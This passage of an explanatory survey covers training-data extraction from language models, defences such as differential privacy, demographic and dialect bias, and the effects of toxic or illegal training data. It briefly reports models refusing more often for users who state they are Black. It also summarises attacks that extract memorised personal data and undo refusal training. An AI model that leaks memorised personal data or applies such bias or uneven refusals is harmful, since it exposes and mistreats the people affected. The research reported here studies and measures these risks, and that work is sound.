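Three years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, tested the model then behind ChatGPT. In normal use it seemed to reproduce almost none of its training data. They found an unusual kind of request that made it stop behaving like an assistant and produce raw web text, some of it memorised. For $200 they recovered more than 10,000 training examples, confirmed by matching the output against nine terabytes of public web data. Of the outputs they tested for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised personal data. They told OpenAI about the flaw and waited 90 days before publishing. The method did not work on any other commercial model they tried.

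They also showed that an attacker doesn't need a copy of the corpus to extract training data. This answers a common doubt about the prefix test, that an attacker who has the text leading up to a phone number probably has the phone number too. They generated a billion tokens from each of nine open models without using the corpus to write their prompts. The output of the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model contained 1.28 million different 50-token sequences from its corpus, most of them presumably harmless.

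### Extraction from more recent models

The best evidence on newer commercial models concerns books. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover the first Harry Potter novel from four such models. In a single run with each, they obtained 95.8% of the text nearly word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They chose their books because an earlier study had found them heavily memorised in a Llama model, but most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

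A famous novel is easy to extract because copies and quotations of it are all over the web. The experiment shows that commercial safeguards don't reliably stop a model from reproducing text it has memorised, but not that the same models would reveal an ordinary person's address, which they may never have stored.

According to Cooper and colleagues, developers' release reports, including those for Llama and Gemini models, typically include results from the prefix test. But the test makes only one attempt per passage, so it misses text that repeated sampling would extract. Hayes and colleagues add that extraction rates for personal details should be measured separately, because a leaked phone number matters more than a leaked licence agreement.

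Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) report such rates for open-weight models in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*. They took passages from the part of The Pile that comes from Common Crawl, gave each model the 200 tokens before an email address, Twitter handle or phone number, and counted exact matches. The numbers in the model names below are billions of weights.

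| Model | Email addresses (of 4,695) | Twitter handles (of 9,005) | Phone numbers (of 3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 167 (3.6%) | 340 (3.8%) | 161 (5.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 329 (7.0%) | 548 (6.1%) | 388 (12.9%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 328 (7.0%) | 591 (6.6%) | 285 (9.5%) |
| GPT-J 6B | 726 (15.5%) | 1,020 (11.3%) | 495 (16.5%) |

As a share of the number tested, phone numbers leaked more than any other personal detail in five of the seven models that Nazare and colleagues studied. The researchers describe Twitter handles as the details that leak most, but that is true only of the raw counts, and they tested three times as many handles as phone numbers.

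GPT-J's high rates are unsurprising, since EleutherAI trained it on The Pile. Meta and Alibaba haven't said whether they trained Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 on these pages, though the results suggest that they used at least some of them. All of these models are small and date from 2024 or earlier. Larger models in the same family generally memorise more, so the rates for a current flagship model could be higher, unless its developer cleaned the data better.

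The phone numbers are the least certain part of the table. Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025), in *Private Memorization Editing*, also tested GPT-J and got a similar figure for email addresses, about 16%, but only 4.03% for phone numbers. The rate evidently depends heavily on which phone numbers the testers choose.

### Memorised or guessed?

A model can give correct personal details without having stored them. If a passage mentions Maria Rossi and the company she works for, anyone could guess that her address is maria.rossi at the company's domain. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that guesses like this account for most reported leaks.

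Luo and colleagues measured how much of each answer the prompt already contained. Their overlap score is the length of the longest string that the prompt and the answer share, divided by the length of the answer. If an address has 20 characters and 18 of them appear in a row in the prompt, the score is 0.9. They tested three mGPT models, whose corpus is public, in 32 languages. The largest, with 13 billion weights, completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. The average overlap was 0.90 for the addresses it got right and 0.50 for the ones it got wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. In many of the successful phone number cases, the prompt contained a nearly identical number, such as a fax line. When the researchers counted only cases with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate fell almost to zero in every language. With enough overlap, the model could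 even complete addresses that were not in its corpus.

Another reason for caution about short strings is that a model can sometimes predict them without having memorised them. Cooper and colleagues tested Ai2's OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages from its training data and on comparable passages written after its training ended. The model correctly predicted the next ten tokens for 7.54% of the old passages and about 1.8% of the new ones, so around a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so predictability could explain hardly any of the matches. Email addresses and phone numbers are usually closer to ten tokens than to fifty, so studies of personal data need this kind of comparison more than studies of novels do.

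Luo and colleagues probably go too far in concluding that personal data is rarely memorised. The mGPT models are old, and the largest divided its capacity among 61 languages. The study's method also discards any email address that resembles its owner's name, as a great many work addresses do, even if the model memorised it.

Another experiment by Nazare and colleagues helps to separate memorisation from guessing. They reworded the English prompts without changing the meaning, and the number of correct email addresses and handles fell to between a quarter and a third of its original level. A guess based on somebody's name should still work after rewording if the name is still there. So perhaps two-thirds to three-quarters of the original successes depended on the exact wording and were probably memorised. For Llama 3.2 3B, that would be roughly 5% of the email addresses tested. The estimate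 is rough because rewording may also have removed some helpful clues.

Models also produce many wrong details. When Nazare and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 7B French translations of the email prompts, 3,326 of its answers contained an email address, but only 210 contained the right one. An attacker would have no easy way to tell which addresses were right, and some of the wrong ones may belong to other real people.

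### What the defences achieve

Carlini and colleagues recommend removing duplicates from the corpus because repetition drives memorisation. However, Nasr and colleagues found that Pythia models trained on a deduplicated copy of The Pile produced slightly more memorised text than those trained on the original. The share of output that was memorised rose from 0.548% to 0.596% for the larger model, with a similar increase for the smaller one. Developers often remove only whole duplicate documents, which leaves repetition within a document. OpenAI had deduplicated GPT-2's corpus this way, but the Reddit links still appeared hundreds of times on one page. A deduplicated corpus is also smaller, so training for the same number of tokens repeats each remaining document more often, which may also help explain the result.

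Removing personal data before training is the most direct defence, because a model can't memorise data it wasn't trained on. But the software used to detect personal data is unreliable, as the audits of The Pile and Dolma showed. Removal also leaves the model without some useful knowledge, such as the phone numbers of hospitals and government offices. Zingg and colleagues consider both removal and the techniques for discouraging verbatim repetition imperfect.

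Developers can also try to make a finished model forget a record, which researchers call unlearning. Nazare and colleagues cite work showing that a fact deleted in English typically survives in Spanish or Chinese. They similarly found that prompts translated into four other languages still extracted between 183 and 195 email addresses from Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 329 in English. They searched the web for 600 of their translations and found no copies, so the model had almost certainly not learned the details from translated pages. A developer who tests a defence only in English may well overestimate how well it works.

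Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests for private or copyrighted text. It costs much less than retraining and stops casual users, but it leaves the memorised text in the weights. In 2023, ChatGPT appeared fifty times more private than any earlier model, until Nasr and colleagues' method raised its rate of memorised output 150-fold. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, a later version of their work, describes two attacks that undo refusal training and recovers thousands of examples from commercial models. In the Harry Potter experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without any attempt to bypass their safeguards. GPT-4.1 resisted much longer and refused to continue after the first chapter.

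A company that runs its own model can also screen the output for personal details, or limit the number of queries, which keeps *n* small in the formula above. Hayes and colleagues found that almost no passage was nearly certain to come out in fewer than ten attempts. None of these barriers works once the weights are public, because anyone running the model can sample without limit, leave out the filter, and cheaply remove the refusal training. Publishing intermediate versions of a model, as fully open developers often do to help researchers, adds some risk as well. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (2024) tested 2,000 personal details from The Pile and extracted 22% with the best single set-up, but 33% by combining versions saved at different points in training.

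Differential privacy is the only one of these defences that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let *D* and *D′* be two corpora that differ in a single record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

If ε and δ are small, adding or removing one record can barely change the probability of any outcome. To achieve this, the software limits how far any one record can shift the weights at each training step, then adds random noise to the combined shift.

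Google trained VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights released in September 2025, with ε of at most 2 and δ of about 10⁻¹⁰, counting each sequence of 1,024 tokens as a record. Suppose a model trained without a certain sequence would produce the phone number in it once in a billion attempts. Including the sequence could multiply that probability by at most e², or about 7.4, and δ adds about 0.1 in a billion, for a maximum of about 7.5 in a billion. Google reported that it detected no memorisation in the prefix test, but also that the model performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier, which is a serious drawback for a commercial developer.

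The guarantee also covers a single record rather than a person. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2020 that somebody's contact details may appear on several web pages, and that nobody has labelled which pages contain whose data. If the details appear in ten different sequences, the factor of e² becomes e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, which makes the guarantee worthless. Differential privacy therefore works best for people whose details appear only once, which are the details a model was already least likely to memorise.

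### Whose data is at risk?

A sceptic could say that extraction does little harm because the extracted data is mostly public already. This was true of GPT-2, whose memorised passages Carlini and colleagues could find through ordinary web searches. A search engine is also still much better for finding a stranger's phone number than a language model that is usually wrong.

"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" still gives several reasons for concern. One person's name, address and phone number had appeared online as the contact details for a software project, and a model may produce them in a conversation that has nothing to do with software. Some of the text GPT-2 had memorised was no longer on the original web pages, so deleting a page doesn't delete what a model has learned from it. Models can also combine true fragments into something false. GPT-2 wrote about a real murder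 from 2013 and named a victim of the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting as the killer.

The objection also fails for data that was never public. Companies fine-tune models, or train them further, on their own records, which may include medical notes or customers' messages. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that how much personal data testers could extract from such models varied with the prompt's language and the model's design and size. How often a detail appeared in the training data did not by itself predict the risk. Details in document headers were among the most common text in one dataset, but the models memorised them only when each training step changed the weights about ten times as much as usual.

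Most people's details appear too rarely for a model to store them. In GPT-2, the threshold for memorising the Reddit links seemed to lie between 17 and 33 repetitions, although the model memorised one 87-character random string that appeared only ten times, all in one document. Larger models need fewer repetitions. The people most exposed are probably those whose details get copied from site to site, for example in press releases, software licences or page footers.

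But a low rate can still affect many people. If a model could reproduce even 1% of the estimated 12.6 million genuine email addresses in The Pile, it could reproduce 126,000. Some would be duplicates or business addresses. Anyone could get the model to produce the others, though usually only with a prompt close to the original text.

### Attributes that the model infers

A model can also reveal things about a person that it never memorised. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) distinguish memorisation, where a model reproduces its training data, from inference, where it works out a personal attribute from the text it is given. They cite research showing that language models can infer a writer's age, location or occupation from ordinary posts and conversations, even when nobody is trying to make them. In their own experiments, success depended on the model and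 how its developers had trained it.

Suppose someone writes online that they plan to retire next spring and that their children had the day off for Thanksgiving in October. The writer is probably a Canadian in their sixties, though the post doesn't mention a country or an age. A human reader could work that out too, but a model can do it for thousands of accounts at very little cost, and can combine clues from posts written years apart.

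Auditing the training data would not reveal this risk, because the model needs only general knowledge, such as when different countries celebrate Thanksgiving, and no data about the writer. Deduplication and differential privacy offer no protection here either, because they limit what a model retains about the people in its corpus, who may not include the writer.

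## How far does training data account for demographic bias in a model's answers?

A model that can infer people's age or background from what they write may also give biased answers based on those inferences. Demographic bias takes two forms that testers can measure from a model's answers. One is different treatment, where the answer changes when only a person's apparent group changes. The other is stereotyped association, where the model links one group to certain jobs or traits more strongly than it links other groups to them. To show that the training data caused the bias, testers also need the data, so most of the evidence on causes comes from fully open models such as OLMo and Pythia.

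### Paired tests

To test for different treatment, researchers give a model the same CV twice and change only the name. Suppose a tester does this with 1,000 CVs and asks each time whether to interview the applicant. The model answers yes to 352 CVs under both names and no to 560 under both. It answers yes to 60 only when the name is Emily, and to 28 only when the name is Lakisha. Emily's interview rate is therefore 41.2% and Lakisha's is 38.0%:

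Gap = (28 − 60) ÷ 1,000 = −3.2 percentage points

The 95% margin of error is about 1.8 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. With a different set of 1,000 CVs for each name, the margin would have been about 4.3 points and the same gap would have been inconclusive. Real audits can be much larger. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 24,024 pairs of fictitious Black and White applicants for 6,006 real job postings.

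In the example, 88 applicants got a different decision under the other name, but most of those differences cancelled out in the average. To capture such differences, *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reports the average size of the differences regardless of direction, as well as the net gap. Two names can also get equal scores even though adding either name changed the score. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named CVs with nameless copies. A version of Gemini scored one weak CV lower under both male and female names, while a version of Claude scored one strong CV higher under both.

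A badly designed test can produce a gap between groups without any bias in the model. Many audits show the model two CVs and force it to choose one. *Beyond the Name* (2026) ran 41,717 paired comparisons on nine open-weight models and found that forced choice produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, meaning that one group's CVs were chosen only 39% as often as the other's. The question format and the position of the CVs caused this gap.

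### How a corpus produces a stereotype

Suppose a corpus has many sentences in which a pronoun refers to a nurse, and 90% of those pronouns are "she". If the model gives "she" probability *q* and "he" probability 1 − *q*, its average penalty during pretraining is

−0.9 log *q* − 0.1 log(1 − *q*)

If "she" makes up 90% of the pronouns used in a given context in the corpus, the training loss is lowest when the model gives "she" a probability of 0.9 in that context. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportion in the corpus. A chatbot that always picks the most probable word will then write "she" every time. It would do the same if the proportion were 52%, so nearly balanced data can still produce completely one-sided output.

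A model also learns to associate words that appear in similar contexts. It represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives these words similar lists. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan and colleagues measured how close words were to each other in embeddings made from web text. European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were. The closeness of 50 occupations to female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in those jobs, so the embeddings partly reflected actual inequality in the labour market. However, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues note in *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024) that such measures may not predict how a model behaves when someone uses it.

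Unequal coverage of dialects also contributes to bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research which found that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets, partly because filters remove it. With so few examples, a model predicts the dialect badly and has little ordinary writing to offset the parodies and insults it also learns from. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on four varieties of English and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. Perplexity averaged 243 for African American English and 71 for Standard American English. The models also used more negative adjectives for varieties with higher perplexity, with a correlation of 0.92, but a correlation across only four varieties is weak evidence.

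### Comparing a model with its corpus

Thaler and colleagues made the most direct comparison of training data and model output. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved a sample of 100,000 documents from Dolma, the corpus behind the first OLMo models, and counted the male and female words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 of the occupations occurred more often with female words, led by homemaker at 84.8%. They then had three versions of OLMo 7B write more than three million texts about people in these jobs. The proportions in the pretrained model's texts closely followed those in Dolma, though women appeared slightly less often than expected from the corpus. Both Dolma and the model under-represented women compared with the US workforce.

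Image models show a similar pattern. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) found that gender bias in Stable Diffusion, and in the image-matching model CLIP, correlated with how often men and women appeared with each occupation or trait in LAION's data. A more respectable source isn't necessarily less stereotyped. *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that "professor" had stronger masculine associations in Wikipedia than in general web text.

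We would expect these correlations if the data caused the bias, but they don't prove that it did. A corpus where "he" appears next to "engineer" also contains male engineers' biographies, films about male engineers and jokes about them, so a correlation can't separate the effect of the pronouns from that of everything else.

### Retraining on altered data

The stronger test is to change the training data, retrain the model and compare the results. Researchers changed training data to reduce bias before they did so to study its causes. *It's All in the Name* (2019) describes an earlier technique that adds a gender-swapped copy of each sentence to a corpus, so that "the woman cleaned the kitchen" appears alongside "the man cleaned the kitchen".

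Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, repeated the last 7% of pretraining (21 billion tokens) for four of their own models, which had between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They started from a saved copy of each model and used the same text in the same order, but changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones. They then tested the models on WinoBias, a set of sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, where the model must decide which worker the pronoun refers to. Stereotyped answers became less common at every size. The largest model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites, and general language ability fell only slightly.

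This is good evidence that pronouns in the data cause this kind of bias, because nothing else changed. It also shows that a late change can reverse an association built up over the first 93% of training. But the treatment was extreme, because the team replaced "he" with "she" instead of balancing the two, and the largest model ended up biased in the other direction.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made a narrower change to OLMo 2 models with one billion and seven billion weights. They picked WinoBias sentences that a model got right when the pronoun fitted the occupation's gender stereotype and got wrong when it didn't. They then swapped pronouns only in documents that mentioned those occupations, and repeated a short stretch of early pretraining. Two runs on identical data gave slightly different results, so they ran each version three times. The swap reduced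 the bias in both models, for both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs, and reduced it more in the smaller model.

Nadkarni and colleagues concluded from their experiments, which also covered factual knowledge, that current methods of picking out the relevant documents don't fully explain a model's abilities or biases. Both retraining studies dealt with pronouns and jobs, which are unusually easy to edit. It's much harder to see what a researcher would swap to remove contempt for a group's way of speaking.

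### Prejudice against African American English

The best-known evidence of bias that persists after post-training comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted a method from linguistics called the matched guise, in which people hear the same content in two dialects and judge the speakers. Their main material was 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They placed each tweet in a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be", without mentioning race, and compared the probabilities that the model gave to various adjectives. For an adjective *x*, the comparison is

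Association(*x*) = average of log [P(*x* given African American English) ÷ P(*x* given Standard American English)]

A positive value means the model links the adjective more with African American English. The team tested twelve versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". These three were also among the top five that Americans chose for African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. When the researchers asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant".

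Hofmann and colleagues also asked models to judge hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said or written. The models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of Standard American English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty over a life sentence in 27.7% and 22.8% of cases, respectively. No court would decide a case this way, but the experiment shows that the association can change a model's decisions as well as the adjectives it chooses.

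To see what post-training had done, the team compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further on human judgements of its answers. The stereotypes the models expressed openly became more favourable, rising on average from 0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2. The stereotypes they applied to the dialect moved from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference small enough to be chance. OpenAI also made other changes between the two models, so the results may not be due to human feedback alone. Larger models also showed less open prejudice than smaller ones but more prejudice against the dialect.

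Hofmann and colleagues attribute dialect prejudice to the training data. The web contains both open racism and mocking imitations of African American English, and they argue that developers' filters and human feedback target only the open racism. This would explain why open racism and dialect prejudice diverged in the models' answers. The researchers also tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and text with errors, and found that a general bias against non-standard writing couldn't account for the results. But they didn't retrain a model on altered data, so the evidence that data causes dialect prejudice is more circumstantial than the evidence about pronouns.

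The prejudice is still present in newer models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) reports tests of 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, run between January and March 2026. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about the writers of matched texts in the two dialects. All 19 were less likely to call the writer hireable when the text was in African American English, by 30.5 percentage points on average. Sixteen were less likely to call the writer intelligent, and the average gap was 17.9 points. The largest gap, 77.4 points, was for professional tone, but it is the hardest to interpret because a model might call any informal writing unprofessional. The hireability result rests on only 15 pairs of texts, which Törnberg composed by applying a list of dialect features, so real writing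 might produce smaller gaps.

Studies that measure probabilities find bias in the same direction, but the effect is sometimes much smaller. In Abdullah and Orji's experiment, a negative adjective was roughly 17% more probable after a sentence in African American English. That was only modestly more than the variation from swapping trivial details, such as whether a person liked red or blue. Some opposite adjectives also both became more probable, such as "dirty" and "clean" for a speaker of the dialect as a potential roommate. Unfamiliar text may therefore disturb a model's predictions generally, in addition to triggering stereotypes.

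### What post-training adds or reverses

Pretraining data can't be the whole explanation, because a finished assistant's biases often differ from the pretrained model's in more than strength. In Törnberg's other experiment, which changed only the name in a short biography, all 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with White names, by 3.1 points on average. Studies of human employers typically find the reverse. Törnberg suspects that developers have overcorrected for the one kind of bias that auditors check most often. Any such correction was narrow, since 18 of the 19 models still rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined.

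Researchers can follow such changes from stage to stage in fully open models. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had four successive versions of OLMo 3 7B write stories about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't specify the worker's gender. The odds that the character was a woman were 2.31 times the pretrained model's after training on sample instructions and answers, 2.77 times after training on preferred answers, and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If half of the pretrained model's characters had been women, a 3.14-fold increase in the odds would raise the share to 76%.

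Gadhia and colleagues then searched the roughly 2.1 million sample instructions and answers for an explanation. Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7%, and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men. Predictions of the model's behaviour based on those counts would have had the wrong direction for most of the jobs. Some of the first jump may come from the prompts, because the pretrained model needed a passage to continue while the later versions received an instruction. This difference can't explain the further rise from 2.31 to 3.14, since the later versions all received the same kind of prompt.

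This result is stronger evidence against explaining bias by simple word counts than against training data as a cause. The examples and preferences used in post-training are also training data, and developers of opaquely trained models usually keep them secret. This data can teach a model to favour a certain kind of character without mentioning women more often, and training on text generated by another model may pass on that model's preferences.

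Human judgements enter at the same stage. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to train the assistant. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), as reported by Haq and Saldías, found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American English and often scored them lower. Such a reward model would push an assistant away from the dialect whatever the pretraining corpus contained.

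Two other studies of OLMo 3 suggest that pretraining and post-training contribute differently to bias. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found that the proportion of bias on its tests rose from 17.8% in the pretrained model to 35.8% after the first stage of post-training and 51.5% after the last. Almost all of the increase was in what the study calls "shallow" bias. "Deep" bias, which made up more than half of the pretrained model's total, rose only from 9.8% to 12.6%. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) located the units that contribute most to biased answers and found that their distribution across the network's layers hardly changed over eight post-training versions. The study concludes that the model learned these patterns mostly in pretraining, but it did not examine any versions from pretraining.

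Safety training can also create unequal treatment. Haq and Saldías gave Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B the same tasks from different users. Some users stated their race or nationality, and others wrote the instruction in a dialect. The models refused more often when a user said he was Black. They almost never refused when the instruction was in African American English, but their answers on sensitive subjects were more negative in tone. The study used only one wording for each dialect, so some of the dialect effect could be a reaction to that wording.

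Training data therefore explains a good deal of the association between gender and occupation in a pretrained model, and probably much of the prejudice against dialects. It's a poorer guide to how a finished assistant will treat people, especially if only the pretraining corpus is available. None of these studies gives the percentage of bias that data causes, and that percentage would probably differ from one bias to another.

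### What tests of answers miss

Törnberg found bias even though 14 of the 19 models had secret weights as well as secret data, but the secrecy prevented any check on the cause. Nobody outside OpenAI can count the pronouns in GPT-5's corpus or retrain the model on an altered version, so Törnberg's theory of overcorrection remains a guess.

Developers can try to reduce a model's bias without its original training data, but the results so far are mixed. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to score tweets in African American English and their Standard American English translations equally on traits such as politeness. When the model rated the tweets separately, the gap between the two versions' scores shrank for about half of the twelve traits but grew for others, including intelligence. When it rated the two versions side by side, the gap grew for eight of the twelve.

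The same sensitivity to setting makes bias easy to miss. Before any fine-tuning, DeepSeek-V3's bias against African American English was about 52% larger on average when it was given both versions of a tweet together rather than separately, which is closer to how an employer would use a model to rank applicants. (Effects of position, like those in *Beyond the Name*, may account for some of that increase.) Tests also detect only bias triggered by the cues that testers vary. An audit that varied only names and asked about hiring would have found Törnberg's models fair to Black applicants, or even biased in their favor, and would have missed the penalty for dialect.

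Refusals also leave a gap in the evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave usable answers to only 69.6% of Törnberg's questions about named people because its safeguards blocked many questions about negative traits, and the analysis had to exclude those. A model that refuses to say whether Lakisha is lazy could still show bias in other tasks, such as ranking her CV below Emily's.

A model can give two inputs the same answer with different probabilities. Kondapally and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B sometimes gave both versions of a tweet similar scores for intelligence but was less confident in a high score for the African American English version. Such a difference matters when software ranks applicants by the model's confidence or when two candidates are nearly tied, though it may do no harm if it never changes an answer. Testers need the model's probabilities to detect it, and companies may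 restrict access to them. Hofmann and colleagues could not get all the probabilities they wanted from GPT-4. Publishing the training corpus would not supply those probabilities, but it would show testers which groups and dialects the data barely covers, so they would know where to look first.

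## Does harmful material in the training data make a model produce harmful output?

We would expect a model trained on abusive text to produce some, since pretraining teaches it to predict whatever is in the corpus. Many developers filter their data on that assumption. For example, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from their pretraining corpus and plan to add filters for other harms. Experiments support the assumption better for some kinds of harm than for others.

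### Abusive language

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) describe the best-known early test in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and had language models continue the first half. They scored the continuations with Perspective, software that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. They counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic. Because abuse is fairly rare on the web, they drew equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity.

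Each model wrote 25 continuations of every prompt. When the prompt was toxic, GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation 87% of the time, and when the prompt was harmless it still did so 50% of the time. GPT-1, which OpenAI had trained on books instead of web pages, had the highest rate for harmless prompts, at 60%. These figures sound worse than they are, because they count the worst of 25 attempts. If every harmless prompt carried the same risk, a toxicity rate of 2.7% per continuation would be enough to produce GPT-3's 50%. (Prompts differ in risk, so the real average was somewhat higher.)

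Gehman and colleagues also examined GPT-2's training corpus and rated 4.3% of its documents as toxic, although OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive Reddit forums. They then trained GPT-2 further on either non-toxic or toxic web documents. The chance of a toxic continuation to a harmless prompt fell from 48% to 23% with the non-toxic documents and rose to 77% with the toxic ones. This is good evidence that training data affects abusive output, but it also shows that later training on clean text doesn't erase what a model learned in pretraining. Perspective, though, shares other classifiers' bias against African American English and tends to overrate the toxicity of sentences that merely mention a minority, such as "I'm a gay man".

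For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), researchers trained models on filtered versions of C4 and The Pile. Removing toxic text made the models less likely to write it, but also worse at recognising it, which is a drawback for moderation. To the researchers' surprise, removing low-quality text made the models *more* likely to write toxic text. Toxicity filters also remove mentions of minority groups, according to research cited in *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023).

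### Can toxic data make a model easier to detoxify?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, deliberately added toxic text to the training data. They trained versions of OLMo with one billion weights on a fixed amount of C4 plus text from 4chan, an online forum notorious for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%. They then tried several ways of making each model more polite.

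One of these was steering. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and researchers can find the direction in which those numbers tend to differ in toxic text compared with harmless text. Steering pushes them the opposite way while the model writes. Li and colleagues also tried a prompt asking for respectful answers, fine-tuning on good answers, and preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The table gives average toxicity, on a scale of 0 to 100, for prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*.

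| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful answers | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan was much more toxic than the model trained only on clean text. After every treatment, it was the less toxic of the two.

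The explanation that Li and colleagues propose depends on how models store concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. If *v*ᵢ is the direction for concept *i*, with length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

Entanglement of *i* = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*

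A value of 0 means the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and a value of 1 means it shares a direction with another concept. Suppose a model trained on little abusive text gives toxicity nearly the same direction as medical vocabulary. Steering it away from toxicity will then make it worse at discussing medicine. With more examples of abuse, the model can give toxicity a more distinct direction, which developers can suppress with less damage.

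Li and colleagues showed, in a tiny model that had to fit twelve patterns into four dimensions, that the rarest patterns became less entangled as they became more common in the data. The evidence from OLMo is less direct. Simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity recognised toxic text more accurately in the model trained with the most 4chan text, but only by about one percentage point on average.

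Strong steering also reduced the 4chan model's general ability to predict text more than the clean model's, so that row of the table makes the 4chan model look better than it should. The comparison under weak steering is fairer because the two models were then almost equally good at predicting text. Toxicity after steering also rose again once the 4chan share passed 10%. Li and colleagues call their result a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic text, but that claim is too strong for models this small. The result does show that developers can't assume that training on the cleanest corpus will produce the least toxic assistant.

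### Illegal and unsafe images

LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse, and an image generator trained on such images may learn to imitate them. Removing these images is necessary but doesn't remove the ability, because image generators combine things they have learned separately. A model trained on pictures of astronauts and pictures of horses can draw an astronaut on a horse, even if no training picture showed one. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult sexual content can combine the two in the same way. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend, much as Thiel suggested, that no dataset include both, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations.

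Nobody can ethically test this defence directly, so Creţu and colleagues used a harmless stand-in, a picture of a child wearing glasses, and trained models on datasets from which they had filtered children. The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94% of the children, which would leave millions in a dataset of billions of images. The filtered models could still produce the stand-in with only a few more attempts, though the children looked at least six years older. Filtering also made the models worse at innocent subjects such as playgrounds. Creţu and colleagues concluded that current filters offer limited protection for closed models and none for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can train the missing concept back in. A stand-in can't settle how a model would behave with the real material, but it does show that a model trained on a dataset free of illegal images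 may still be able to produce them.

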